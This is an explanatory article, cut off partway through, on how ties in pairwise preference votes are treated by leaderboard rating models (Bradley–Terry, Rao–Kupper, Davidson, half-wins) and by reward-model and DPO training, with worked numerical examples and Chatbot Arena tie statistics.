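# How ties are handled in language-model preference training and leaderboards

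## What is a tied judgment, and where do ties come up?

A tied judgment is a verdict that neither of two answers is better than the other. Ties come up often in language-model development because developers learn much of what they know about their models' quality by showing a person, or sometimes another language model, two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. A statistical model then turns the verdicts into scores. The most widely used one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows only for a winner and a loser.

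### One comparison

Suppose someone asks two models to convert 68 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius. Both correctly answer 20 degrees, and one also writes out the formula. A reader who wanted only the number would probably call this a tie. A reader who likes to see the working might pick the longer answer, and a third might pick the shorter one for getting to the point. If one model had answered 22 degrees, nearly everyone would choose the other. If both had answered 22, neither would be better, though "tie" seems an odd word for two wrong answers.

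Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare language models for free, has separate buttons for calling a tie and for rejecting both answers as bad. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows two models' answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons. Two pick a winner, a third calls a tie, and the last rejects both answers. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. The site's operators added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, and the 2025 interface still kept that outcome separate from an ordinary tie, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

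A vote for A or for B is a decisive vote. Neither a tie nor a both-bad vote names a winner, but only in a tie is the voter comparing the answers with each other. Chen and colleagues model a both-bad vote as a voter rejecting both answers because even the better one falls below some minimum quality. Two voters might press "both are bad" when one thinks the answers equally useless and the other thinks A slightly less useless than B, so the vote is a poor guide to whether the answers were equal.

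Chen and colleagues ask people to compare two answers rather than score each out of ten because, as psychologists have long known, choosing between two things doesn't require remembering a standard, and remembered standards drift. Their data support this. In votes on pairs of models that never changed, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend from January to August 2024, though voters rejected both answers more and more often.

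Developers use the comparisons to rank models, as Chatbot Arena does on its public leaderboard, and to train models to write the kind of answer people prefer. Both uses rely on much the same mathematics.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor one number, its score. If model A has score $s_A$ and model B has score $s_B$, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

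The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one unit gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of two units 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding five to every score would not change any prediction. Equivalently, the score difference equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

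Log-odds therefore add up along a chain, so the results of A against B and of B against C determine how often A should beat C, even if nobody has compared A with C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls this the product rule. A leaderboard with more than a hundred models depends on it because many pairs get few or no votes.

Leaderboards usually print the scores in Elo points, a scale from chess. On it, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

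$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. The two formulas describe the same curve in different units, with one unit of Bradley–Terry score equal to $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 Elo points. A 20-point Elo lead can look large on a leaderboard, but it means winning 53% of the time.

Bakshi and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B, the larger of two models that Meta released together, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes (those that weren't ties) against the smaller Llama 3 8B. This corresponds to odds of 1.83 to 1, a score difference of 0.61, or about 105 Elo points. But the two models' results against the same other opponents imply only 60.3%, or about 73 points. Bakshi and colleagues found that across families of related models, voters tell near-copies apart more sharply than one score per model would predict. The Bradley–Terry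 model is therefore an approximation even for votes that have a winner.

### From comparisons to trained models

For training, developers need a score for each answer, since a model has to learn which of its own possible replies to a given prompt is the better one. A reward model provides this. It is a neural network, typically a language model with its last layer replaced, that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The developer trains it on pairs in which a judge has preferred one answer, $y_w$, over another, $y_l$ (the letters stand for winner and loser). The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

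$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to answers instead of models. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero, 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer two units higher, and 2.13 when it scores that answer two units lower. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so every pair in the training data pushes the scores of its two answers further apart, even if only slightly. Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

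Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers directly. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference policy, the model from which training started. The loss is

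$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms measures how much more (or less) probable an answer has become since training began, and that change serves as the reward. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the reference policy. At the start the two policies are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training then multiplies the preferred answer's probability by 2.7 and divides the rejected answer's by 2.7, the logarithms of these changes are 1 and −1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the loss drops only to about 0.60. A larger $\beta$ would turn the same shift in probabilities into a larger margin, so the loss would push the model less strongly to move further from where it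 began.

### Why a tie does not fit

Swap the two models in the Bradley–Terry formula and the result is the chance that B beats A. Add the two chances together:

$$\sigma(s_A - s_B) + \sigma(s_B - s_A) = 1$$

The probabilities of a win for A and a win for B add up to one whatever the scores are, which leaves no probability for a tie.

The Bradley–Terry model can describe two language models that split a hundred votes evenly, but not two that tie a hundred times. It gives models with equal scores a 50% chance each of winning, which leaves no probability for a tie. The two cases differ because voters who split evenly may hold strong and opposite opinions, while voters who call a tie see no difference worth a vote.

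Predictions are usually scored by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome. The Bradley–Terry model gives ties zero probability, so its score on them is infinite. For example, the PyPI page for *leaderbot*, a Python package that fits several ranking models to Chatbot Arena votes, compares those models, and the Bradley–Terry rows have "inf" in the column for ties.

The training losses have a similar gap. Both need one answer labeled $y_w$ and the other $y_l$, and a tie doesn't determine which is which.

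### How common are ties?

Ties are common enough that how they are handled affects a large part of the data, though published figures for their frequency disagree by more than one would expect. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three open datasets from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots: 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 with models that search the web, and 30,000 with models that look at images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each are draws, the arena papers' word for ties, and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses.

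Two figures from Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) are harder to reconcile. Their paper, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, reports that ties made up 20.4% of 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons as of September 2024. The slides for their conference talk on the same work put ties at "over a third" of the data.

The both-bad votes very probably account for the difference. Chen and colleagues counted ordinary ties and both-bad votes separately in the public log of 1,795,852 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to mid-August 2024. Ordinary ties make up 18.7% and both-bad votes 17.0%, for a total of 35.7%, or just over a third. Without the both-bad votes, ties are 22.5% of the remainder, close to the 20.4% in the paper. The *leaderbot* package, which comes from the same group, also fits this explanation, since ties make up between 20% and 25% of the votes for each of its 20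 top-ranked models. The slides don't include a breakdown, so the explanation rests on this arithmetic, which leaves a gap of two percentage points. The paper's set is also smaller than the log without its both-bad votes (about 1.37 million against 1.49 million), so Ameli and colleagues must have selected their votes somewhat differently.

The 30–40% tie rate that Tang and colleagues report probably has the same cause, since they describe only wins, losses and draws on a site that offers four buttons, though they don't say how they treated the fourth. Comparing tie rates between papers requires knowing how each one counted that button, because the same votes can produce a tie rate of 35% or 19%.

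The combined figure also rises over time because both-bad votes become more common. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of unchanged models, the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and nearly all of the increase came from a drop in decisive votes. The share of ordinary ties changed by −0.09 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fourteen pairs of models met often in both 2023 and 2024, and the both-bad share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Counting both-bad votes as ties therefore makes voters look less and less able to tell models apart, when they had actually become more easily disappointed by both answers.

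The tie rate also depends on which models are compared. Using the same log, Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 35% of votes between unrelated models, 44% between two versions of one model, and 43% between two sizes of one generation. (These figures appear to include both-bad votes, since they repeat one of their checks with "plain ties only".) Answers with more similar wording also tied more often. This is awkward for a company with a new release, because ties are most common in the comparison it cares about most, the new version against the old one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched pairs on the Arena.

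Tie rates vary across other datasets. Of the 7,738 early Chatbot Arena votes used in *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting the biases of judge models, only 10.5% are ties and 19.3% are "both bad". In MT-Bench, a benchmark of set questions with human votes on the answers, 357 of 1,199 votes (29.8%) are ties and none are "both bad". In PandaLM, another set of human-labeled comparisons, 10.9% are ties. Judge models also call ties, and *DIAL* leaves out one of them, StableLM 2 12B, because it did so more than half the time on every dataset.

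Figures on ties between 2026 models are harder to find, because the papers published this year still use old votes. The votes that Chen and colleagues analyze end in August 2024, and the Arena set in *DIAL* compares the first GPT-4 with models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, all from 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to guess from these data whether that has made ties more common.

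### Four treatments

Computing scores or training a model from such votes requires a way to handle ties. The simplest is to discard them and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. The half-win rule keeps them and counts each tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. Forced choice prevents ties by requiring the judge to name a winner even when the answers seem equal. Extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, such as the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, give a tie its own probability.

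## What does each treatment make of the same votes?

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and 40 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 call a tie. A leads under all the usual treatments, but its lead ranges from 35 to 50 Elo points depending on how the ties are handled. Chance alone could produce any of these leads in 100 votes, so the example serves only to show how the rules differ. Below, $d$ is the score gap $s_A - s_B$.

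### Discarding, half-wins and forced choice

Discarding the ties leaves 40 votes against 30. The gap in the Bradley–Terry model is the logarithm of the odds:

$$d = \ln\frac{40}{30} = 0.288$$

At about 174 Elo points per unit, that is a lead of 50 points.

The half-win rule gives each side 15 more wins, so A has 55 and B has 45:

$$d = \ln\frac{40 + 15}{30 + 15} = \ln\frac{55}{45} = 0.201$$

The lead is now 35 points. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes half-wins as the simplest way to include ties, since they only require changing the win counts before fitting the usual model. Chess ratings also count a draw as half a win.

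Both numbers are correct. A won 57% of the decisive votes, which corresponds to a 50-point lead, and scored 55% when a tie counts as half a win, which corresponds to a 35-point lead. The half-win score misleads readers who take it as a prediction about decisive votes.

These votes don't determine the forced-choice result, which depends on how the 30 undecided voters would have chosen. If they had split evenly, A would lead by 35 points, as with half-wins. If they had split four to three in A's favor, like the other voters, A would lead by 50, as with discarding. If fewer than ten had chosen A, B would lead.

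### Rao and Kupper: a threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that some judges can't detect a small difference, so their model includes a threshold below which a judge calls a tie. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes the judge as estimating the difference between the two scores, with some error, and declaring a tie if the estimate is smaller than the threshold.

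Write $\eta$ for the threshold. A wins when the judge's estimate is above $\eta$, B wins when it is below $-\eta$, and everything in between is a tie. If the error follows the logistic curve, as in the Bradley–Terry model, then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \eta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \eta)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d - \eta) - \sigma(-d - \eta)$$

Papers often write the same model with strengths $\alpha_A = e^{s_A}$ and $\alpha_B = e^{s_B}$ and with $\theta = e^{\eta}$:

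$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A + \theta\alpha_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,\alpha_A\alpha_B}{(\alpha_A + \theta\alpha_B)(\theta\alpha_A + \alpha_B)}$$

Swapping A and B in the first fraction gives the chance that B wins. When the threshold is zero, $\theta$ equals 1 and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Raising the threshold makes a tie more likely and a win for either model less likely. Two equally strong models tie with probability $(\theta - 1)/(\theta + 1)$.

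For the 100 votes, the best fit makes the two win chances equal to the observed shares, 0.40 and 0.30. Undoing the logistic function gives

$$d - \eta = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} = -0.405, \qquad -d - \eta = \ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} = -0.847$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $2d = 0.442$, so the gap is 0.221, or 38 Elo points. Adding them gives $-2\eta = -1.253$, so the threshold is 0.626.

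Rearranging the two equations shows that the Rao–Kupper gap for two models is the average of two Bradley–Terry gaps. One comes from discarding the ties (40 wins against 30, or 0.288), and the other from counting each tie as a full win for both models (70 against 60, or 0.154). Their average is 0.221.

### Davidson: Luce's choice axiom

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a principle about choice rather than a description of how the judge decides. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should depend only on those two options. Adding a tie button should therefore not change the ratio of A's wins to B's wins, which should always equal the ratio of their strengths, $\alpha_A/\alpha_B$.

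The Rao–Kupper model violates the axiom, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out. In the example, the ratio of A's wins to B's is 1.33, but the ratio of their fitted strengths is 1.25.

Davidson kept the axiom and added one requirement, that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win chances (the square root of their product). Hunter explains why a geometric mean is natural here. The models' merits lie on a line when they are measured by the logarithms of their strengths, and the geometric mean is the midpoint of that line. The formulas are

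$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A + \alpha_B + \nu\sqrt{\alpha_A\alpha_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\alpha_A\alpha_B}}{\alpha_A + \alpha_B + \nu\sqrt{\alpha_A\alpha_B}}$$

and the chance that B wins has $\alpha_B$ on top. The tie parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. At zero there are none, and the model is Bradley–Terry again. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note, two equally strong models tie with probability $\nu/(2 + \nu)$. (Chen, Yang and colleagues write $2\nu$ where the formulas above have $\nu$, so their value of 1 is 2 here.)

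The fit for the 100 votes takes two lines:

$$d = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.30} = 0.288, \qquad \nu = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.30}} = 0.866$$

The gap is 50 Elo points, exactly as if the ties had never happened.

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models also differ in how quickly ties become rarer as the gap in strength between two language models grows. With the parameters just fitted, both predict ties in about 30% of votes between equally strong language models. At a gap of 2 (347 Elo points), the Rao–Kupper model predicts ties in 13% of votes and the Davidson model in 22%. At a gap of 4, the figures are 2% and 10%. A leaderboard that pairs very strong language models with very weak ones could in principle show which model's predictions are more accurate.

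### Why Davidson agrees with discarding

Firth and colleagues list the property responsible. Given that a vote isn't a tie, the chance that A wins under Davidson's model is $\alpha_A/(\alpha_A + \alpha_B)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability of all 100 votes therefore splits into two factors. Writing $\tau$ for the chance of a tie, it is proportional to

$$\big[\tau^{30}(1-\tau)^{70}\big] \times \big[\sigma(d)^{40}\,\sigma(-d)^{30}\big]$$

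Someone who discarded the ties would maximize only the second factor. The first factor is largest when $\tau$ is 0.30. With only two models, some value of $\nu$ gives $\tau = 0.30$ for any gap, so the first factor doesn't affect the estimated gap.

H. A. David, who wrote a standard book on paired comparisons, considered this a flaw, according to *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025), a study of how to rate chess players from drawn games. Suppose voters cast another 900 votes on A and B, all ties. The record is now 40 wins for A, 30 losses and 930 ties, and most people would conclude that the two models are almost indistinguishable. Counting ties as half-wins puts A about 3 points ahead and Rao–Kupper puts it 26 ahead, but Davidson and discarding ties still put it 50 ahead.

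Edwards gives an example in the opposite direction. A player with 48 wins and 24 losses has a strength ratio of 2. Another player has 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws. Counting each draw as half a win and half a loss gives the same 48 to 24 record, but Davidson's model gives a ratio of 4. In Elo terms, Davidson's model puts the first player's lead at 120 points and the second's at 241, while the half-win rule gives 120 for both.

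Part of this difference is a matter of units. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, asked which model of draws would justify scoring a draw as one half, since the chess formula has none of its own. They proved that the rule finds the most likely scores under these chances:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d)^2$$

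Counting a tie as half a win treats each vote as two Bradley–Terry contests, with a tie when each side wins one. This is Davidson's model with $\nu$ fixed at 2 and every score halved. In Edwards' second record, the fitted $\nu$ happens to be exactly 2, so the half-win lead of 120 points and the Davidson lead of 241 give the same predicted votes.

In the example with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, $\nu = 2$ fits badly. With the half-win gap of 0.201, it predicts 30% wins for A, 20% for B and 50% ties, but the voters gave 40%, 30% and 30%. Counting a tie as half a win can therefore be a sensible way to score models and still predict votes poorly. The rule assumes that equal models tie half the time, whereas both tie models, fitted to these votes, put that rate at about 30%.

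| Treatment | Calculation for 40 wins, 30 losses, 30 ties | Gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | ln(40/30) | 0.288 | 50 |
| Half-wins | ln(55/45) | 0.201 | 35 |
| Rao–Kupper | threshold 0.626 | 0.221 | 38 |
| Davidson | tie parameter 0.866 | 0.288 | 50 |

Each of the two tie models has two adjustable numbers, the gap and the tie parameter, so both fit the 40, 30 and 30 split exactly. The votes therefore can't show which model is right, and the two differ only in what a gap means.

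When only two models are compared, the four rules do put the same one ahead. Every formula in the table gives a positive gap when A has more wins than losses and a negative gap when it has fewer. Adding the same number to both sides can shrink a lead but can't reverse it.

### Three models

Now add a weaker model, C, and let 100 people vote on each pair.

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
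|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| A against C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| B against C | 30 | 5 | 65 |

A and B do equally well against each other, and both beat C overall. A wins a clear majority of its votes against C and loses a fifth of them, while B mostly ties with C and hardly ever loses.

With three models the gaps no longer come from one logarithm each, because three scores have to account for three pairs. The fitted scores instead satisfy a balance. Write $W_i$ for the number of wins of model $i$ and $n_{ij}$ for the number of votes between $i$ and $j$. Setting the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood to zero gives

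$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Each model's actual wins must equal the wins that the scores predict for it.

Discarding ties leaves 70, 80 and 35 votes on the three pairs. A has 35 + 60 = 95 wins, B has 35 + 30 = 65 and C has 20 + 5 = 25, so the equations are

$$95 = 70\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + 80\,\sigma(s_A - s_C)$$
$$65 = 70\,\sigma(s_B - s_A) + 35\,\sigma(s_B - s_C)$$
$$25 = 80\,\sigma(s_C - s_A) + 35\,\sigma(s_C - s_B)$$

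Any two of the equations imply the third, because the wins and the votes both add up to 185. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to zero. This gives scores of 1.245 for A and 1.366 for B. With these scores, the first equation predicts 32.9 wins for A against B and 62.1 against C, which add up to 95. B is 0.121 ahead of A, or about 21 Elo points.

Under the half-win rule every pair keeps its 100 votes. A has 50 wins against B and 70 against C, for a total of 120. B has 50 and 62.5, or 112.5, and C has the remaining 67.5:

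$$120 = 100\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + 100\,\sigma(s_A - s_C)$$
$$112.5 = 100\,\sigma(s_B - s_A) + 100\,\sigma(s_B - s_C)$$
$$67.5 = 100\,\sigma(s_C - s_A) + 100\,\sigma(s_C - s_B)$$

With C at zero again, A scores 0.727 and B scores 0.623. A now leads by about 18 points, which reverses the earlier ranking from the same 300 votes.

Equations like these have no closed-form solution, so software solves them iteratively. The standard method, which Hunter traces back to Zermelo in 1929, starts with guessed strengths and repeatedly replaces each model's strength with its number of wins divided by the sum of $n_{ij}/(\alpha_i + \alpha_j)$ over its opponents. This converges on the best fit, provided that the models can't be split into two groups where one never beats the other. Discarding ties can break this condition. If C had tied often but never won, discarding its ties would leave it with no wins,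 and the fit would push its score down without limit. Counting each tie as half a win would keep the score finite.

### Why the order reverses

Discarding ties removes the 65 tied votes between B and C, which are the best evidence that B is not much better than C. B is left with 30 wins and 5 losses against C, a ratio of six to one, while A's ratio against C is only three to one. Since A and B are even against each other, this difference puts B ahead of A.

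Discarding ties also changes the mix of opponents each model is scored against. A wins a slightly larger share of its remaining votes than B (63% against 62%), but two-thirds of B's remaining votes are against A, a strong opponent, while more than half of A's are against C. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for opponent strength, so it ranks B first. Each pair received the same number of votes, so B's opposition looks stronger only because voters tied B with C so often.

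These voters called ties on 65% of the votes for one pair and 20% for another, which suggests that ties carry information about the models. If a tie meant only that the voter was in a hurry, the rates should be similar across pairs, and B's 30 wins to 5, with ties discarded, would be the better evidence.

### Davidson puts A first too

With two models, Davidson's model agreed with discarding. With three it sides with half-wins, and the likelihood shows why. Write $t_{ij}$ for the number of ties between $i$ and $j$, $T$ for the total number of ties, and $S_i$ for a model's tally, its wins plus half of its ties. In Davidson's formula, each tie multiplies the likelihood by $\nu\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j}$, and a square root is a power of one half. Each tie therefore adds half a power of $\alpha_i$ and half a power of $\alpha_j$, while each win adds a whole power of the winner's strength. Collecting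 the powers gives

$$L = \frac{\nu^{T}\prod_i \alpha_i^{S_i}}{\prod_{i<j}\left(\alpha_i + \alpha_j + \nu\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j}\right)^{n_{ij}}}$$

The wins and ties of a model enter only through its tally. Taking logarithms and setting the slopes to zero gives the equations for the fitted scores:

$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\left[P(i \text{ beats } j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(i \text{ ties } j)\right], \qquad T = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ ties } j)$$

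The actual tally must equal the predicted tally, and the actual number of ties must equal the predicted number.

Now suppose every pair has the same number of votes, $n$. Call the expression in square brackets $h(s_i - s_j)$. It rises with the gap, and it equals one half when the gap is zero. A model never plays itself, but we can add a make-believe match of $h(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to every model's sum without changing any difference between tallies. For any two models $i$ and $k$,

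$$S_i - S_k = n\sum_{j}\big[h(s_i - s_j) - h(s_k - s_j)\big]$$

where the sum now runs over all models. If $i$ has the higher score, every bracket is positive, so $i$ has the higher tally. The reverse holds too, so the order of the scores must be the order of the tallies. Edwards gives Davidson's original proof, which takes more algebra and reaches the same point. The argument works for every value of $\nu$. It also works for half-wins, with $\sigma$ in place of $h$.

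The tallies are 120 for A, 112.5 for B and 67.5 for C, so Davidson's model must rank them in that order. The proof doesn't cover discarding ties, because that leaves the pairs with unequal numbers of votes (70, 80 and 35).

Fitting Davidson's model gives A a score of 1.233 and B a score of 1.057, with C at zero and $\nu$ at 1.38. A leads B by 31 points. The three pairs now share one tie parameter, and no single value can produce tie rates of 30%, 20% and 65%, so the fit partly accounts for the differences by moving B's score closer to C's. This weakens David's objection, since ties do affect scores once there are other pairs to compare them with.

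The fitted model still matches the tie counts poorly. It predicts 41, 37 and 38 ties on the three pairs where voters called 30, 20 and 65. Giving each pair its own tie parameter would fix this, and Ameli and colleagues consider doing so, but they settle on a version with fewer parameters because of the risk of overfitting. In Davidson's model, separate parameters would again let each pair's ties fit perfectly at any score gap, so the ties would stop influencing the scores and B would return to first place.

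| Treatment | A | B | C | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 1.245 | 1.366 | 0 | B by 21 points |
| Half-wins | 0.727 | 0.623 | 0 | A by 18 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.896 | 0.685 | 0 | A by 37 points |
| Davidson | 1.233 | 1.057 | 0 | A by 31 points |

### Where Rao–Kupper goes its own way

The Rao–Kupper model also puts A first, but its ranking doesn't always follow the tallies, as Edwards notes Davidson pointed out. Half-wins and Davidson's model always count a tie as exactly halfway between a loss and a win, while under Rao–Kupper the value of a tie depends on the opponent. At the fitted scores above, a tie with C takes B only 40% of the way from a loss to a win, because B should have done better against a weaker model.

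This can change a ranking. If B's record against C were 45 wins, 4 losses and 51 ties, with the other pairs unchanged, B's tally would be 120.5, against 120 for A. Half-wins and Davidson would both put B narrowly ahead, and discarding ties would put B further ahead. Rao–Kupper would put A ahead by about 11 points, because it lowers B's rating for tying with C so often.

Which behavior is better depends on what a ranking is for. Most people would be annoyed by a league table whose order disagreed with its points column, and Edwards calls agreement with the tallies a desirable, perhaps essential, property. He tried to fix Davidson's model by making the strength ratio equal the ratio of expected tallies. This gave the same answer as half-wins for two players but could rank three players in an order that disagreed with their tallies. He eventually recommended estimating the strengths first, without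 letting the tie parameter influence them, and then fitting the tie parameter. That is close to using half-wins for the ranking and a tie model only for predictions.

Public arenas don't collect the same number of votes for every pair, so the proof doesn't cover their rankings. With unequal votes, a model's tally depends partly on which opponents it faced, and even half-wins and Davidson's model may produce different rankings.

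Reversals aren't always common in practice. *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley–Terry Model* (2020) used comparisons between subwards, a type of district, to study urban deprivation in Tanzania. Its main analysis picked a winner at random for each tie. Counting ties as half-wins instead gave a ranking with a correlation of 0.993 to the original, and discarding them gave 0.995 (1 would mean identical rankings). Discarding ties did make the richest and poorest subwards look more extreme, as expected, since ties pull scores together. Even with correlations this high, neighbors in a ranking can trade places, which matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where people look most.

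## Why do developers discard tied pairs before training, and what is lost?

Developers discard tied pairs because reward-model training and DPO both need a winner, and because adding near-ties to ordinary DPO tends to produce a worse model. But a model trained only on clear wins never learns to recognize ties, and it can develop strong preferences between equally good answers.

### How published recipes leave ties out

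*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta asked annotators to compare two answers and grade their preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The scale had no grade for a tie, so an annotator who saw no difference had to record a weak preference for one side. Meta trained its reward model and its DPO models on only the top two grades and discarded the rest as too similar. This removed many real but small preferences, and probably also the ties, which annotators would have marked "marginally better".

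Alibaba built Qwen2's preference pairs in a way that avoided ties. In one stage of training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and only the best and the worst became a DPO pair, as the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, the developers of its successor, Qwen2.5, checked answers by running code or matching known solutions. They paired only answers that passed with answers that failed, so two correct answers or two wrong ones never formed a pair. This gave about 150,000 pairs, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

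More recent recipes state their cutoffs openly. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which presents a method for making a model safer, scores each answer for risk and keeps a pair only if the scores differ by more than a set margin. The preferred answer must also fall below a risk ceiling, because otherwise DPO would teach the model to prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers.

*DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that extract text from document images, applies similar rules. It gives each answer the average of four scores and discards the pair if both answers score poorly. If at least one answer scores 900 or more, it keeps the pair only when the gap is at least 200 points, so it would discard a pair scoring 950 and 800. Both recipes treat "too similar" and "both bad" as separate reasons to discard a pair, much as the Arena has separate buttons for them.

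Some datasets contain ties that no filter of this kind can find, because nobody compared the answers. *DCRM* (2025), a study of how to measure the quality of preference pairs, notes that developers sometimes label pairs by ranking the models that wrote them, so the stronger model's answer always wins. If both models correctly convert 68 degrees Fahrenheit to 20 degrees Celsius, the stronger model's answer is still labeled as better.

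### What the filters remove

Discarding explicit tie labels removes the pairs that a judge considered equal. Training only on the decisive votes in the public Arena log would discard more than a third of it, including the both-bad votes. Datasets made for training rarely contain tie labels. Chen, Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that annotation guidelines usually tell people to pick a side, and that no substantial preference dataset at that time included ties marked by annotators.

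Requiring a minimum score gap removes close pairs whether or not anyone would call them ties, and it depends on accurate scores. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset widely used for DPO, GPT-4 scored answers from 17 models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference-training datasets, found that GPT-4 often gave the preferred and rejected answers the same score. The scores are also noisy, since people agreed with UltraFeedback's preferences only 59–68% of the time.

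*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs have a gap below 1.0. But elsewhere it counts 18,653 pairs (about 31%) below 1.0 and about half below 1.5. By either count, a modest-sounding cutoff of 1.0 would discard a large part of the dataset.

Filtering by disagreement removes pairs where judges contradict one another or the label, but these aren't necessarily ties. Judges who split evenly may each have a strong preference, and a pair is mislabeled if everyone but the recorded annotator prefers the other answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tries to tell these cases apart by training ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders and measuring, for every pair, how much higher each model scores the answer labeled as preferred. If the average difference is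 well above zero, the preference is strong. If it is near zero, the pair is ambiguous, and if it is below zero, the label may be wrong.

Many of the score differences, averaged across the ten reward models, were near zero, even though the models had trained on those pairs. An average near zero could mean that all ten models scored the two responses similarly, or that they found large differences in opposite directions. Only the first case looks like a tie, and the standard deviation across the models helps distinguish the two.

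*When Data is the Algorithm* describes a simpler filter, which discards a pair whenever an independently trained reward model scores the rejected answer higher. That reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels, so the filter would remove about a quarter of the pairs. But it would miss about half the ties, because when two answers are equally good, the label is close to random and the reward model should agree with it about half the time.

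Developers can also filter out inattentive users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses the preferences users express when a chatbot shows them two answers, and infers from the data how attentive each user is. Keeping only the top 80% of users raised the DPO-trained model's average reward score by more than 10% and its win rate over the starting model by roughly 5%. This method removes careless votes on both easy and hard pairs, while keeping careful users' judgments between very similar answers.

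### Why a near-tie can spoil DPO

The DPO loss treats every pair as a win, and a narrow win looks the same to it as a landslide. Write $m$ for the reward margin. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial m} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of the loss is the strength with which training pushes the two answers apart. At the start, every margin is zero and the slope is −0.5, so a pair of equally good answers gets the same push as a pair in which one answer is right and the other is nonsense. At a margin of 2, the slope has shrunk to −0.12.

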